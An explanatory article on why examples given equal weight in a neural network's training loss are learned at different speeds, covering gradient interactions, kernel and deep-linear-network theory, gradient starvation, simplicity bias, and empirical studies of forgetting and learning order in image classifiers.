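# Why equal weight in the training loss does not mean equal learning across examples

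## What an average loss weighs, and what it means to learn an example

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A large language model has billions. During training, a program repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures how badly it predicts each one, and changes the parameters slightly to lower the average of these measurements. In ordinary training, each example counts the same in that average, but the network still learns some examples in the first few steps and others only near the end. It learns some and later forgets them, and it never learns a few at all.

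Equal weights in the training loss are compatible with unequal learning, because the average falls whenever the total loss across examples falls, however that decrease is divided among them.

### Loss, gradient, step

The loss on one example is a number that is high when the prediction is bad. A network that classifies pictures outputs a probability for each possible label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.3. Language models work the same way on text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with the next token as the correct label.

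With $n$ examples, and with $\theta$ standing for all the parameters together, the training loss is

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(\theta),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$. The factor $1/n$ is the example's nominal weight. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis that follows training one example at a time, uses the statisticians' name for this average, the empirical risk. It stands in for the loss over every case the model could ever meet, which nobody can compute.

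The gradient $g_i$ of example $i$ lists how fast $\ell_i$ changes as each parameter is raised slightly. It points in the direction in which $\ell_i$ rises fastest, so training moves the other way. One step of size $h$ subtracts $h$ times the average of all $n$ gradients from the parameters. Since $n$ is usually enormous, practitioners compute each step from a small random batch of examples, which is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The examples still have equal nominal weights on average.

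### What the weight attaches to

"Equal weight" in the training loss can mean equal weight per token or per document. A 900-token document has nine times the weight of a 100-token document if tokens are weighted equally, but the same weight if documents are. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026), a report on a multimodal model, covers both conventions with one formula, in which a document of $n_i$ tokens gets a weight proportional to $n_i^\alpha$. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 weights tokens equally, 0 weights documents equally, and ½ is a compromise. The developers used ½ for training on very long inputs so that the longest samples would not dominate training.

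| Rule | Long document's weight | Short document's weight | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal tokens (α = 1) | 90% | 10% | 2.2 |
| Square root of length (α = ½) | 75% | 25% | 2.5 |
| Equal documents (α = 0) | 50% | 50% | 3.0 |

The model and the texts are the same in all three rows. Equal weights at one level produce unequal weights at another. When each document has equal weight, each token of the short text weighs nine times as much as a token of the long one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes the same point about sequences of different lengths.

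In pretraining, the first and longest phase of a language model's training, the unit that gets equal weight depends on how engineers cut up the text. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes a common method in which engineers join short documents and split long ones until every sequence has exactly 2,048 tokens. Sequences then have equal weight, and so do tokens, but a document's weight grows with its length. According to *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the developers of the language model Gopher instead drew documents uniformly at random from each part of their collection and cut a stretch of at most about 30,000 bytes from each document, so a novel twenty times as long as an article had far less than twenty times its weight.

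In fine-tuning, a pretrained model trains further on prompts paired with good responses. The standard loss averages over only the response tokens, so prompt tokens have a nominal weight of zero. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* that several widely used training programs computed this average incorrectly. When a batch is too large for memory, the program works through it in mini-batches. The faulty code took the mean of each mini-batch and then the mean of those means, which gives each mini-batch equal weight however few response tokens it holds. As a result, many people who thought they were weighting tokens equally were not. The error has no effect in pretraining, where every mini-batch has the same number of tokens. Fixing this fault alone raised one model's average benchmark score from 48.3 to 49.1, a gain no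 larger than the spread between repeated runs. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents an open recipe for fine-tuning, reports a related fault and fixes it by summing the token losses instead of averaging them. The current instructions in Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation* have the program divide the summed loss by the number of predicted tokens across all mini-batches.

Whether tokens should have equal weight is a separate question. Helm, Daheim and Gurevych (2025) point out in *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* that predicting some tokens takes far more context than predicting others, and they improved models' handling of long texts by weighting tokens unequally. The algebra of a training step is the same for any unit, as long as the average counts each unit once.

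### Three things "learned" can mean

Saying that a model has learned an example can mean that its loss on the example is low now, that the loss stays low as training continues, or that the model also does well on similar new cases, such as a paraphrase of the sentence or another picture of the same animal. A model can meet any one of these criteria and fail another.

Even a loss that is low now is hard to interpret, because texts differ in how predictable they are. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* found lower average losses on computer code and scientific papers than on Wikipedia and general web text, but this is little evidence that the models understood physics better than encyclopedia articles. If a text records fair coin flips, a model can average a loss below 0.69 per flip only if it has memorized them, meaning that its fit depends on having trained on those particular flips.

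Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured learning in all three senses in one experiment. They added passages about invented people and institutions to the pretraining data of OLMo, an open language model, and tracked the probability the model gave to key phrases after every training step. Some tests repeated a sentence from the passage word for word, some paraphrased it, and some required the model to combine several sentences. They measured immediate gain as the rise in log probability from just before the model saw the passage to the peak within the next 50 steps. They measured retention as the share of the total gain remaining a given number of steps after the model last saw the passage.

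The probability jumped each time the model was trained on a passage, then sank again. The jump was largest for the exact wording, smaller for paraphrases and smallest for combined facts. In one arm of the experiment, the model was trained on the identical passage ten times, 100 steps apart; in another, it was trained on ten different wordings. Identical copies produced bigger gains on every kind of test, but the model also forgot them faster, and by step 2,000 the two arms were about equal. So the identical copies look better learned if the model is tested just after the last presentation, but not if it is tested some thousand steps later.

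An average can hide opposite changes on individual examples. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, trained six existing models further on newer web pages and compared their answers before and after, question by question. On true/false questions about older news, OLMo2-7B's accuracy rose by 16.7 points, with 26.0% of the questions going from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell by only 0.3 points, yet about one in six of its answers changed from right to wrong or wrong to right. Some of these changes must be luck, since guessing gets half of all true/false questions right, but the net figure doesn't show any of them. Loss curves can hide changes in the same way, so *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) tracks the loss on each data point separately and groups the points whose losses change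 together.

### What one step does to one example

How much does a single training step lower the loss on example $i$? The step changes the parameters by $-\frac{h}{n}\sum_j g_j$. For a small step, the change in a loss is close to the dot product of its gradient with the change in the parameters (multiply matching entries of the two lists and add up the results). Therefore

$$\Delta \ell_i \approx -\frac{h}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} g_i \cdot g_j .$$

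The error in this approximation shrinks with the square of $h$. Ren first derives the version for two examples, one the model trains on and one the researcher watches, and then sums over the dataset.

The factor $1/n$ is the same for every pair of examples, but the dot products differ. The term with $j = i$ is the squared length of the example's own gradient, which is never negative, so to this approximation an example's own contribution never hurts it. Every other term can have either sign. If $g_i \cdot g_j$ is positive, a training step on one example also helps the other, and if it is negative, the step hurts the other.

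Take three examples with gradients $(1, 0)$, $(1, 0)$ and $(-0.5, 1)$. The third gradient is the longest, at about 1.12 against 1. The sums of dot products are:

- for each of the first two examples, 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5
- for the third, −0.5 − 0.5 + 1.25 = 0.25

With $h = 0.3$, the first two losses each fall by 0.15 and the third by 0.025, so the first two fall six times as fast. If we trained on each example alone, the third loss would fall fastest. It falls slowest here because its gradient partly opposes those of the other two examples, which reinforce each other. To make all three losses fall at the same rate in this step, we would have to multiply the third by 12/7, about 1.7.

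An example's effective influence, meaning how much it changes the model, can thus be far from its nominal weight. This influence also changes during training. Ren shows that with cross-entropy, the push from an example is proportional to the gap between the predicted probabilities and the correct label. Once the model gives the right label a probability of 0.99, the gap nearly closes and the example barely changes the model, though its nominal weight is still $1/n$. Influence also depends on how similar examples are. When Ren trained a network for one step on a handwritten 4, the predictions for a picture of a 9 shifted much more than those for a 0, and they shifted towards "4", the wrong answer. Other researchers have measured how often gradients align or interfere in much larger networks.

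Ren's account of mislabeled examples shows how a network can learn an example late even though it has the same weight in the loss as all the others. In a small artificial dataset with three classes, some points lay in the middle of one class but had the label of another. Early in training, the network's prediction for such a point moved towards the class of its neighbors, because there were many of them and their gradients pushed it in the same direction. As the network fit the neighbors, their gradients shrank. The point's own gradient then became dominant and moved the prediction to the wrong label.

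This analysis applies to one step of plain gradient descent. The widely used optimizer Adam rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, which changes how each example affects the others. In reinforcement learning, a reward replaces the loss, and which examples appear depends on the model's own outputs. The order of steps also matters over a whole run, so one can't just add them up. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) note in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that data from late in training has more influence on the finished model.

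### Where unequal learning comes from

Suppose a model has a single parameter $w$ and predicts the number $w$ for every example. Nine examples have the correct answer 0, the tenth has the correct answer 1, and the loss is the squared error. The average loss is lowest at $w = 0.1$, where the nine have a loss of 0.01 each and the tenth has a loss of 0.81. This is *inequality at the optimum*, meaning that even the model with the lowest training loss fits some examples better than others. Longer training would not change this, because the ten gradients add up to zero at $w = 0.1$ and so the step is zero, although the tenth example's gradient is nine times as large as any other. A second parameter that let the model make a different prediction for the tenth example would remove the inequality. Multiplying the tenth example's loss by nine would also remove it by moving the optimum to $w = 0.5$,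 where every example has an unweighted loss of 0.25, but the unweighted average would rise from 0.09 to 0.25.

The calculation with three gradients does not imply this. A model with enough parameters might fit all three examples perfectly. The third would then lag only because the model learns the other two faster and training stops before it catches up, which is *inequality along the path*. Changing the weights can help here too, but for a different reason. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) analyzes a simplified network in which larger weights on rare classes change how fast the network learns them relative to common ones. The benefit depends on when training ends.

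*Choice among ties* occurs when several models have the same training loss and something else selects one of them. Two models can both have an average loss of 0.5 when one has losses of 0.5 and 0.5 and the other has 0.1 and 0.9. Ties also occur when every training loss is zero. Suppose a model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and is trained on one example, the input $(1, 1)$ with the answer 2. Any two parameters that add up to 2 fit this example exactly. Gradient descent from zero raises both parameters equally and ends at $(1, 1)$, while a method that adjusts only the first ends at $(2, 0)$. On the new input $(1, 0)$, the first model predicts 1 and the second predicts 2.

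Large networks often have more than enough parameters to fit their training data, so Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, treats how the training algorithm selects a solution as a separate question. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) studied this question for linear models like the one above, where changing the algorithm can change which perfect solution training reaches. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that in neural networks, too, the optimizer affects both the kind of solution training reaches and how fast it gets there. In experiments on financial data, *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) found that different optimizers led to different functions even when their errors on new data were statistically indistinguishable.

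The loss, the data and the range of possible models together determine the inequality between examples at the optimum, so anyone who knows all three can calculate the 0.01 and the 0.81 without training anything. Predicting which of the three examples a network will have learned by its thousandth step, or whether it will answer 1 or 2 to a new input, also requires knowing the starting parameters, the optimizer and when training stops.

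## Mathematical models in which equally weighted examples are learned at different speeds

In least-squares regression, examples with equal weight in the loss can be learned at different speeds, and the model is simple enough to work out a whole training run on paper. The prediction for example $i$ is $\theta \cdot x_i$, the sum of its input features $x_i$ weighted by the parameters $\theta$, and the loss is half the squared error.

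### One rate for each pattern of error

Let $r_i$ be the error on example $i$, meaning the prediction minus the correct answer. A step on example $j$ moves the prediction for example $i$ in proportion to $x_i \cdot x_j$, which measures how similar the two inputs are. For very small steps, the list $r$ of all $n$ errors therefore changes as

$$\frac{dr}{dt} = -\frac{1}{n} K r, \qquad K_{ij} = x_i \cdot x_j .$$

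The matrix $K$ stays constant throughout training, which is what makes the model solvable. Certain patterns of error across the examples, the eigenvectors of $K$, keep their shape and only shrink. Any starting error is a sum of such patterns. If $c_k$ is the amount of pattern $k$ in the error and $\lambda_k$ is its eigenvalue, then

$$c_k(t) = c_k(0)\, e^{-\lambda_k t/n}.$$

Each component shrinks exponentially and independently of the others. The nominal weight $1/n$ is the same in every rate, so all differences in speed come from the eigenvalues.

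Suppose two components have rates $\lambda_k/n$ of 1 and 0.01. At time 4.6, the first has shrunk to 1% of its starting size and the second to about 95%. The second takes until time 460 to reach 1%. If the two started out equal in size, the average loss has fallen by 54% at time 4.6, almost entirely because the first component shrank.

For example, a training set might contain ten examples with identical inputs and answers and an eleventh whose input is orthogonal to theirs. All inputs have length 1, and each example has a weight of 1/11 in the loss. The error that the ten share has an eigenvalue of 10, because a step on any one of them reduces the error on all ten, while the error on the eleventh has an eigenvalue of 1. The model therefore learns the ten examples ten times as fast as the eleventh. When the error on the eleventh has halved, the error on the ten has fallen to about a thousandth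 of its initial value. Multiplying the eleventh example's loss by ten would make the speeds equal.

If the ten are only nearly identical, with a similarity of 0.99 between any two, their shared error has an eigenvalue of 9.91, but any difference between their errors has an eigenvalue of 0.01. Suppose nine of them are labeled 1 and the tenth is mislabeled −1. The model soon predicts about 0.8 for all ten. It then fits the tenth's label about a hundred times more slowly than it learns the unrelated example. Similarly, a network first moved its predictions for Ren's mislabeled points towards their neighbors' class.

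### Wide networks and the neural tangent kernel

For small changes in its parameters, a neural network's predictions behave almost like a weighted sum of fixed features. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, proved that as a network's layers get wider, its parameters move so little that this approximation holds throughout training. Each entry of $K$ is then the dot product of the gradients of two examples' predictions, and researchers call $K$ the neural tangent kernel. With squared error, one can compute every learning rate from the untrained network and the data before training begins. Lee and colleagues also trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 images of handwritten digits for 131,072 steps, and found that the kernel changed less in wider networks.

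In these wide networks, the eigenvalue of a pattern depends on how quickly the correct answer varies as the input changes. Slowly varying (low-frequency) patterns have large eigenvalues, so networks fit them first, a tendency that *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) named spectral bias. In *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020) worked out how this bias combines with the number of similar examples. In their model, the time to learn a pattern of frequency $\kappa$ near a given input grows as $\kappa^d/p$, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions and $p$ is the density of training examples there. With two dimensions, doubling the frequency makes learning take four times as long, and doubling the density halves the time. The division by $p$ is the continuous version of the effect of the ten similar examples. This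 dependence on density also makes it hard to choose when to stop training. In one of their simulations, the network needed 40 epochs (passes through the data) to fit the slow pattern where examples were sparse, and by then it had fitted most of the fast pattern where examples were dense. If the fast pattern is noise, no single stopping time suits both regions.

An isolated wrong label is a sharp local change, so spectral bias should make networks fit it late. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) found that, in a test with corrupted labels, accuracy on clean test data rose steeply early in training, which suggests that the network fitted the correct labels first. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) measured the bias in modern image classifiers in *Spectral Bias in Practice*. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs,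 the networks learned higher-frequency functions for classes with more varied pictures.

The approximation fails when $K$ changes during training. According to *Spectra of the Conjugate Kernel and Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020), this happens in networks whose width is comparable to the number of training examples. The kernel gains new components that are highly predictive of the labels, so rates computed before training should understate how fast such networks learn the patterns that matter for the task.

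Under cross-entropy, a network that can classify every training example correctly can always lower the loss further by making its outputs larger, so its parameters never settle. *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (Yu, Tian and Chen, 2025) proves that the kernel of any finite-width network trained with this loss eventually departs from the theoretical kernel. The result applies to training that continues forever, so the starting rates may still describe the early part of a run. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) shows that changing the optimization landscape can keep the kernel nearly constant.

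### Deep linear networks learn in steps

Exponential decay is fastest at the start, but real loss curves often stay flat for a while and then drop. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, reproduced these drops in a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity, which can compute only what a single layer could. They described the data as a set of patterns, each of which pairs a direction in the inputs with a direction in the outputs. The strength $s$ of a pattern is the size of the correlation between the two. For uncorrelated inputs and suitable starting weights, the network's version of each pattern grows from a small value $u_0$ as

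$$u(t) = \frac{s\, e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/u_0},$$

where $\tau$ sets the unit of time. The learning time is roughly proportional to $1/s$. Growth starts slowly because each layer's gradient is proportional to the weights in the other layer, and both are small at first. As one grows, it speeds up the other.

Take patterns of strength 10 and 1, with $u_0 = 0.001$ and $\tau = 1$:

| Time | Strong pattern learned | Weak pattern learned |
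|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 0.3% |
| 0.7 | 99% | 0.4% |
| 2.0 | 100% | 5% |
| 3.5 | 100% | 52% |
| 5.0 | 100% | 96% |

An example whose answer depends on the weak pattern barely improves until well after time 1. A single layer trained on the same data would learn the same percentage of both patterns at any moment. The second layer therefore creates the inequality, although it does not change what the model can represent or where the loss is lowest. The inequality disappears with further training unless the network has fewer hidden units than there are patterns, in which case it never learns the weakest ones.

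Saxe and colleagues found similar curves in a network with a nonlinear activation function, but cautioned that this probably depends on the task. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extends the explanation to more kinds of network. On a plateau, the network is near a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction. At each saddle, a smaller network could compute the same function, and with each drop in the loss the network starts using one or a few more units. A unit can be a neuron, an image filter or an attention head (a component that combines information from different tokens in a language model).

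The cause of the steps varies between architectures. In linear networks, the strongest pattern in the data grows fastest, and if all patterns are equally strong, the plateaus between steps disappear. In a simplified form of attention, the head that starts with the largest weights outgrows the rest, so plateaus remain even when the patterns are equally strong. Large random starting weights generally prevent the steps, and networks with the tanh activation function probably don't show them in general. Zhang and colleagues analyzed only two-layer networks. For deeper networks, *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis et al., 2026) proves results about how training escapes the first saddle and suggests that similar steps follow. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) predicts the order in which two-layer networks learn the components of a solution to modular arithmetic (clock arithmetic).

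Whether strong patterns are learned first also depends on the optimizer. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) analyzed a simplified version of Muon, an optimizer that DeepSeek used for its V4 model. Muon rescales the update to each weight matrix so that all of its independent directions have about the same size. Deep linear networks trained with the simplified version learn all patterns at the same speed, and they finish learning the weak ones first because those have smaller target values. With the same loss and data, gradient descent finishes the strong patterns first.

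### Gradient starvation

In least squares, learning one component never slows another. Cross-entropy does couple them because, as Ren showed, an example's push fades once the model predicts it well. For two classes, with labels $y_i$ of 1 or −1, the training signal for the weight on feature $j$ in a linear model is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)\, y_i\, x_{ij},$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label of example $i$. Suppose that two features both predict the labels and the first is stronger. At the start every $p_i$ is 0.5, so both features receive a clear signal. The weight on the first feature grows faster and soon raises most of the $p_i$ by itself. Once it has raised them to 0.993, each example pushes about 75 times less than it did at first, on both features alike. The second feature is as informative as ever, but the examples that could have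 taught it to the model hardly produce a gradient any more. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives this process its theory.

Longer training helps very little, even though the signal never quite reaches zero. In a model with a single feature of size 1, the factor $1 - p$ falls to 0.01 after about 100 units of time and to 0.001 only after about 1,000.

*Gradient Starvation* illustrates the effect with two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then shifted the points slightly so that a line could just separate them, and the network learned a boundary that used almost only the horizontal coordinate. Neither longer training nor switching to Adam restored the curved boundary.

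The formal definition of starvation is narrower than this explanation. It assumes training with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that gives the loss a minimum at finite parameter values. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if making $i$ stronger lowers the fully trained model's response to $j$. For a linearized network with two classes and two features, the paper proves that the stronger feature starves the weaker one when the two are slightly coupled. Starvation in this sense is a property of the optimum of the penalized loss, which is different from the slower learning that the vanishing signal causes during training.

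The paper proposes replacing weight decay with a penalty on large outputs, which keeps the model from becoming so confident that its examples stop contributing to training. One test used images of digits whose color matched the label about 85% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in testing. The new penalty raised accuracy on the test images from 23.7% with ordinary training to 68.4%. This improvement is weaker evidence of starvation than it looks, because the researchers had made a quarter of the training labels wrong, so the digit's shape matched the label only 75% of the time. Even the best possible model of the training data would therefore follow the color when color and shape disagreed. The researchers also tuned the method using the test images.

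A second test, on photographs of celebrities, bears more directly on equal weighting. The task was to tell blond hair from dark hair. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training images, and each of their 1,387 pictures had the same nominal weight as any other. Ordinary training classified 94.6% of all test images correctly but only 40.4% of those in the worst group. A variant of the output penalty, with four settings to tune, raised the worst group's accuracy to 83.2% and lowered the average to 91.6%.

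Two papers from 2026 apply the idea to transformers, the architecture behind most language models. *Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) considers a network in which the attention layer must learn which inputs matter, while a later layer can memorize the answers. It proves an upper bound, proportional to the square root of the loss, on the gradient that reaches the attention layer. If memorization cuts the loss a hundredfold and the other factors stay the same, the bound falls tenfold. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) also uses the term gradient starvation, for the slow learning of meaning compared with grammar, but its proposition is closer to the eigenvalue argument. In its model, the loss near a minimum curves steeply in the directions that correspond to grammar, so those directions dominate each update. Progress on meaning is slow from the start in this model, and learning grammar doesn't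 remove the signal for learning meaning.

### How completely networks can ignore a feature

To test whether networks neglect useful features, researchers need data in which the neglected features are at least as useful as the others. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built such data for *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. Each example had 50 coordinates, any one of which was enough to predict the label perfectly. A single threshold separated the two classes on the first coordinate, but the classes alternated in five bands on each of the other 49, so a model needed several thresholds there. The researchers then rotated the data at random so that no network could simply read off the first coordinate.

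They measured the network's reliance on a feature by giving each test example a randomly drawn value for it, which broke the link between the feature and the label. They then scored how well the network still ranked one class above the other, with 1.0 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for chance.

| What the researchers randomized | Score |
|---|---|
| The one simple coordinate | 0.5 |
| All the complex coordinates together | 1.0 |

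Three types of network gave this result, even with 249 complex coordinates and only one simple one. The networks could have learned the complex coordinates, since they reached 100% accuracy when the researchers removed the simple one. On images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, four standard image classifiers also relied entirely on the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer.

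In these tests, the simple feature already predicts every label, so the networks can reach a low training loss without the complex ones. In a further experiment, the researchers made the simple coordinate uninformative for 10% of the examples, which limited a model using it alone to 95% accuracy. The other coordinates, now with seven bands each, still predicted every label. The networks reached only 94% to 95% accuracy on new data, and randomizing the simple coordinate reduced their accuracy to chance. Yet their accuracy on the training examples was between 98% and 99.9%. They must have fitted most of the ambiguous training examples in a way that did not carry over to new ones, which suggests memorization.

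Later work shows that networks do not always ignore complex features. Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, also joined digits to photographs, but each digit only narrowed the label to two options. For example, training images with the digit 1 always showed a car or a cat. On test images that mixed digits and photographs freely, the network labeled 99.7% of those with a 1 as car or cat. It used the photograph to choose between the two, labeling 99% of the dogs in this group as cats. So the network learned the complex feature where the simple one left the label open. Starvation would predict this, since examples the model can't yet predict keep producing gradients.

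*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) adds the amount of data to the explanation. It treats learning as compression, in which a complex feature lengthens the description of the model but shortens the description of the labels given the model. The added model length is fixed, while the reduction in label length grows with every example. The theory therefore predicts that networks switch from simple shortcuts to complex features once the dataset is large enough, and networks did so on a partly synthetic benchmark. The theory is consistent with Shah and colleagues' results for perfectly predictive simple features, because a second feature would not shorten the description of the labels any further. The noisy experiment is harder for the theory to explain. Complex features would have shortened the description of the labels in that experiment, and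 the dataset was large enough for networks to learn those features on their own, but the networks still did not switch. A larger dataset might have produced the switch, or gradient descent may sometimes fail to find the best compression.

### When the loss does fix the result

The eleven regression examples differ tenfold in learning speed, but every error goes to zero if training continues long enough. If the data also rule out all but one setting of the parameters, the finished model has no trace of which example was learned first. The loss determines the final function if only one function attains the lowest loss, even if several parameter settings compute it, and training continues until it reaches that function. In Saxe and colleagues' deep linear networks, only one function attains the lowest loss when there are enough hidden units, and there are no inferior local minima in which training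 could get stuck.

Large networks usually meet neither condition. They have enough parameters to fit their training data with many different functions. If a network can classify its training data perfectly, no finite setting of its parameters minimizes the cross-entropy loss. Developers also normally stop pretraining a language model after a planned number of tokens, while its loss is still falling. Weight decay can restore a single minimum in a linearized network, but the penalty then helps determine which function the network learns.

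A network can fit all its training examples and still do poorly on new ones. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a small linear network to translate four numbers from seven input formats into seven output formats, using only 14 of the 49 format combinations for training. Gradient descent and a simplified version of Muon both drove the training loss to zero. The network trained with gradient descent also gave the right answers for the other 35 combinations, because it had learned one representation that all the formats shared. The network trained with simplified Muon had memorized the 14 combinations separately and did poorly on the rest.

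## Records of single examples over a training run

The solvable models predict that networks learn frequent, simple patterns early and isolated or contradictory examples late. Researchers test this in real networks by recording how a network does on each example throughout training. Much of the early work used image classifiers, whose datasets are small enough to check every picture many times.

### Forgetting events in image classifiers

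Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting During Deep Neural Network Learning*, counted forgetting events, in which a network gets an example wrong after having got it right. They checked an example only when it came up in a training batch, just before the network trained on it, because testing every example after every training step would have taken too much computation. A network can forget an example and relearn it between two checks, so the counts are lower bounds. They called an example unforgettable if the network learned it at some point and got it right at every later check.

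| Dataset | Images | Unforgettable in all five runs | Removable without loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 91.7% | up to 80% |
| Permuted MNIST | The same digits, with every image's pixels shuffled in the same way | 75.3% | up to 50% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs of animals and vehicles | 31.3% | up to 30% |

The shuffle in the second dataset destroys no information, since anyone who knows it can undo it, but the shuffled set had about 9,800 fewer unforgettable images than the original. The networks were convolutional, so they detect local patterns such as the bar of a 7, which the shuffle scatters across the image. Example difficulty therefore depends on the network as well as on the data.

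Largely the same examples were hard to retain from run to run, even though each run started from different random parameters and used different random batches. Across ten runs, the correlation between one run's forgetting counts and another's averaged 89.2%. As a control, Toneva and colleagues replaced the real training steps with random ones made by shuffling the gradients from ordinary training. Under these steps, the network forgot an example at most twice, and usually less than once, so chance alone does not explain the high counts.

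The researchers then gave 20% of the CIFAR-10 pictures random labels. Examples with wrong labels were forgotten most, and none of them was unforgettable. The same pictures had far fewer forgetting events with their original labels. This comparison is better evidence about causes than the rest of the record, because the researchers changed the labels themselves. In the unaltered data, the most forgotten pictures tended to look unusual, such as a truck against a brown background. But many properties of a picture vary together, and a forgetting count cannot separate their effects.

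Counting answers as right or wrong also ignores how much the network's probabilities change. With ten classes, a drop from 0.34 to 0.32 in the probability of the correct class can make the answer wrong, while a drop from 0.99 to 0.6 leaves it right. The counts would mean little if most forgetting events were small drops, but the more often the network forgot an example, the wider the margin by which it tended to be wrong at those moments (the rank correlation between the number of events and the margin, which is negative for wrong answers, was −0.74).

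For the last column of the table, the researchers retrained networks from scratch without the least forgotten examples. On CIFAR-10, removing 35% of the pictures this way lowered accuracy on new pictures by less than 0.2 points, whereas accuracy fell quickly when they removed pictures at random. The least forgotten pictures had the same nominal weight as the rest, but the network could do without them as long as the others remained.

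In another experiment, a network trained alternately on 5,000 "unforgettable" pictures, which earlier networks had never forgotten once they learned them, and 5,000 "forgettable" ones, which those networks had forgotten at least once. The network lost little accuracy on the unforgettable set while training on the forgettable one, but it lost much of its accuracy on the forgettable set while training on the unforgettable one. The network may be able to learn most of what is in the unforgettable pictures from the forgettable ones. The unforgettable pictures may also just have wider margins, so that the same rise in loss causes fewer errors on them.

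### A shared order of learning

Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, asked whether separate networks learn the same examples first. They trained many copies of a network from different random starts, and for each picture they calculated the share of copies that classified it correctly after a given number of epochs. Nearly all the copies were right on some pictures and nearly all were wrong on the others, and as training continued, pictures moved from the second group to the first. If the copies had learned independently and each had reached 60% accuracy, about 60% of them would have been right on any given picture.

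This pattern appeared on every standard image dataset they tried and on a collection of programming questions. To compare different kinds of network, they averaged each picture's share over the whole of training, so pictures that networks learn early get high scores. On ImageNet, the scores from two groups of ResNet-50 networks correlated at 0.99. The correlation was still 0.87 between ResNet-50 and AlexNet, an older and much less accurate network. ResNet-50 first learned the pictures that AlexNet could learn, then learned others. Networks with no nonlinear operations also started with the same pictures as their nonlinear counterparts.

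The order in which networks learned images hardly depended on the particular training examples either. When Hacohen and colleagues divided a dataset of clothing images into 60 parts and trained separate networks on each part, the networks learned a common set of test images in almost the same order.

Three further experiments limit what could explain the shared order:

- On artificial data, such as points from two largely overlapping bell-shaped clouds, networks learned the examples in unrelated orders. Gradient descent does not impose a common order on every dataset.
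- Networks that trained on randomly assigned labels reached 100% training accuracy, but again in no common order.
- AdaBoost, a method that combines many simple classifiers, learned CIFAR-10 in a different order from neural networks, with a correlation of only 0.35. So the dataset does not fix the order by itself.

Hacohen and colleagues also found that the same example can be easy in one dataset and hard in another, though they left the reason open. One possible reason comes from the regression model with eleven examples, which would learn any of the ten identical examples as slowly as the eleventh if the other nine were missing. Kishida and Nakayama (2019), in *Empirical Study of Easy and Hard Examples in CNN Training*, proposed a similar explanation for photographs. The pictures with the lowest loss early in training looked alike, while those with the highest loss were varied. If most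 dogs in a dataset are white, they argued, the white dogs produce similar gradients that dominate the first updates, so the network learns the black dogs later. They did not test this by changing the proportion of white dogs.

How stable the order looks depends on what one records. Hacohen and colleagues reported that once most networks had learned an example, they rarely forgot it, whereas in the earlier study fewer than a third of the CIFAR-10 pictures were unforgettable. These results are compatible because a majority vote among many networks, taken at a few points in training, does not show the brief lapses of single networks. The earlier study did not count a picture as unforgettable if a network forgot it even once in any of five runs.

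Early and late measures of difficulty differ much more. Kishida and Nakayama selected the tenth of CIFAR-10 with the lowest loss near the start of training and again at the end. Depending on the network, the two sets shared only 13% to 24% of their pictures, compared with 10% by chance. For the tenth with the highest loss, the overlap was 17% to 28%. A picture that a network learns early may therefore not be among those it fits best at the end of training.

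### Unequal accuracy for groups of equal size

If some groups of pictures are easier for a network to learn than others, training on the same number of examples from each group will not produce equal accuracy. In *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, Bell and Sagun (2022) measured this effect and asked whether training on several groups together makes the differences in accuracy larger.

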